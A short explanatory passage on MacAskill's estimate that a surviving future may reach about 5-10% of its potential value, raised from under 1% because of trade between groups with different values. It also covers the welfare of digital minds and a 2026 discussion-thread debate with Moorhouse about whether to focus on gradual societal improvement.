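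Some of those affected couldn't bargain for themselves. For instance, developers might design digital minds that never complain, even if their lives are bad. But if protecting these minds were cheap, a minority who cared about them could pay the majority to treat them well.

MacAskill now guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will achieve about 5% to 10% of its potential value on average. His earlier estimate was below 1%, and he raised it mainly because of the possibility of trade. In April 2026, a reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* argued that if we will probably miss such a narrow target, we should concentrate on steadily improving society instead. Moorhouse noted in the same thread that even a future with a tiny fraction of the possible value could be far better than the world today. The reader's approach may also be easier to agree on, since people with very different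 ideas of the best future can still want many of the same improvements now. But some improvements could make later bargains harder, for example if people divided up distant galaxies before anyone had spoken for the beings who would live there.
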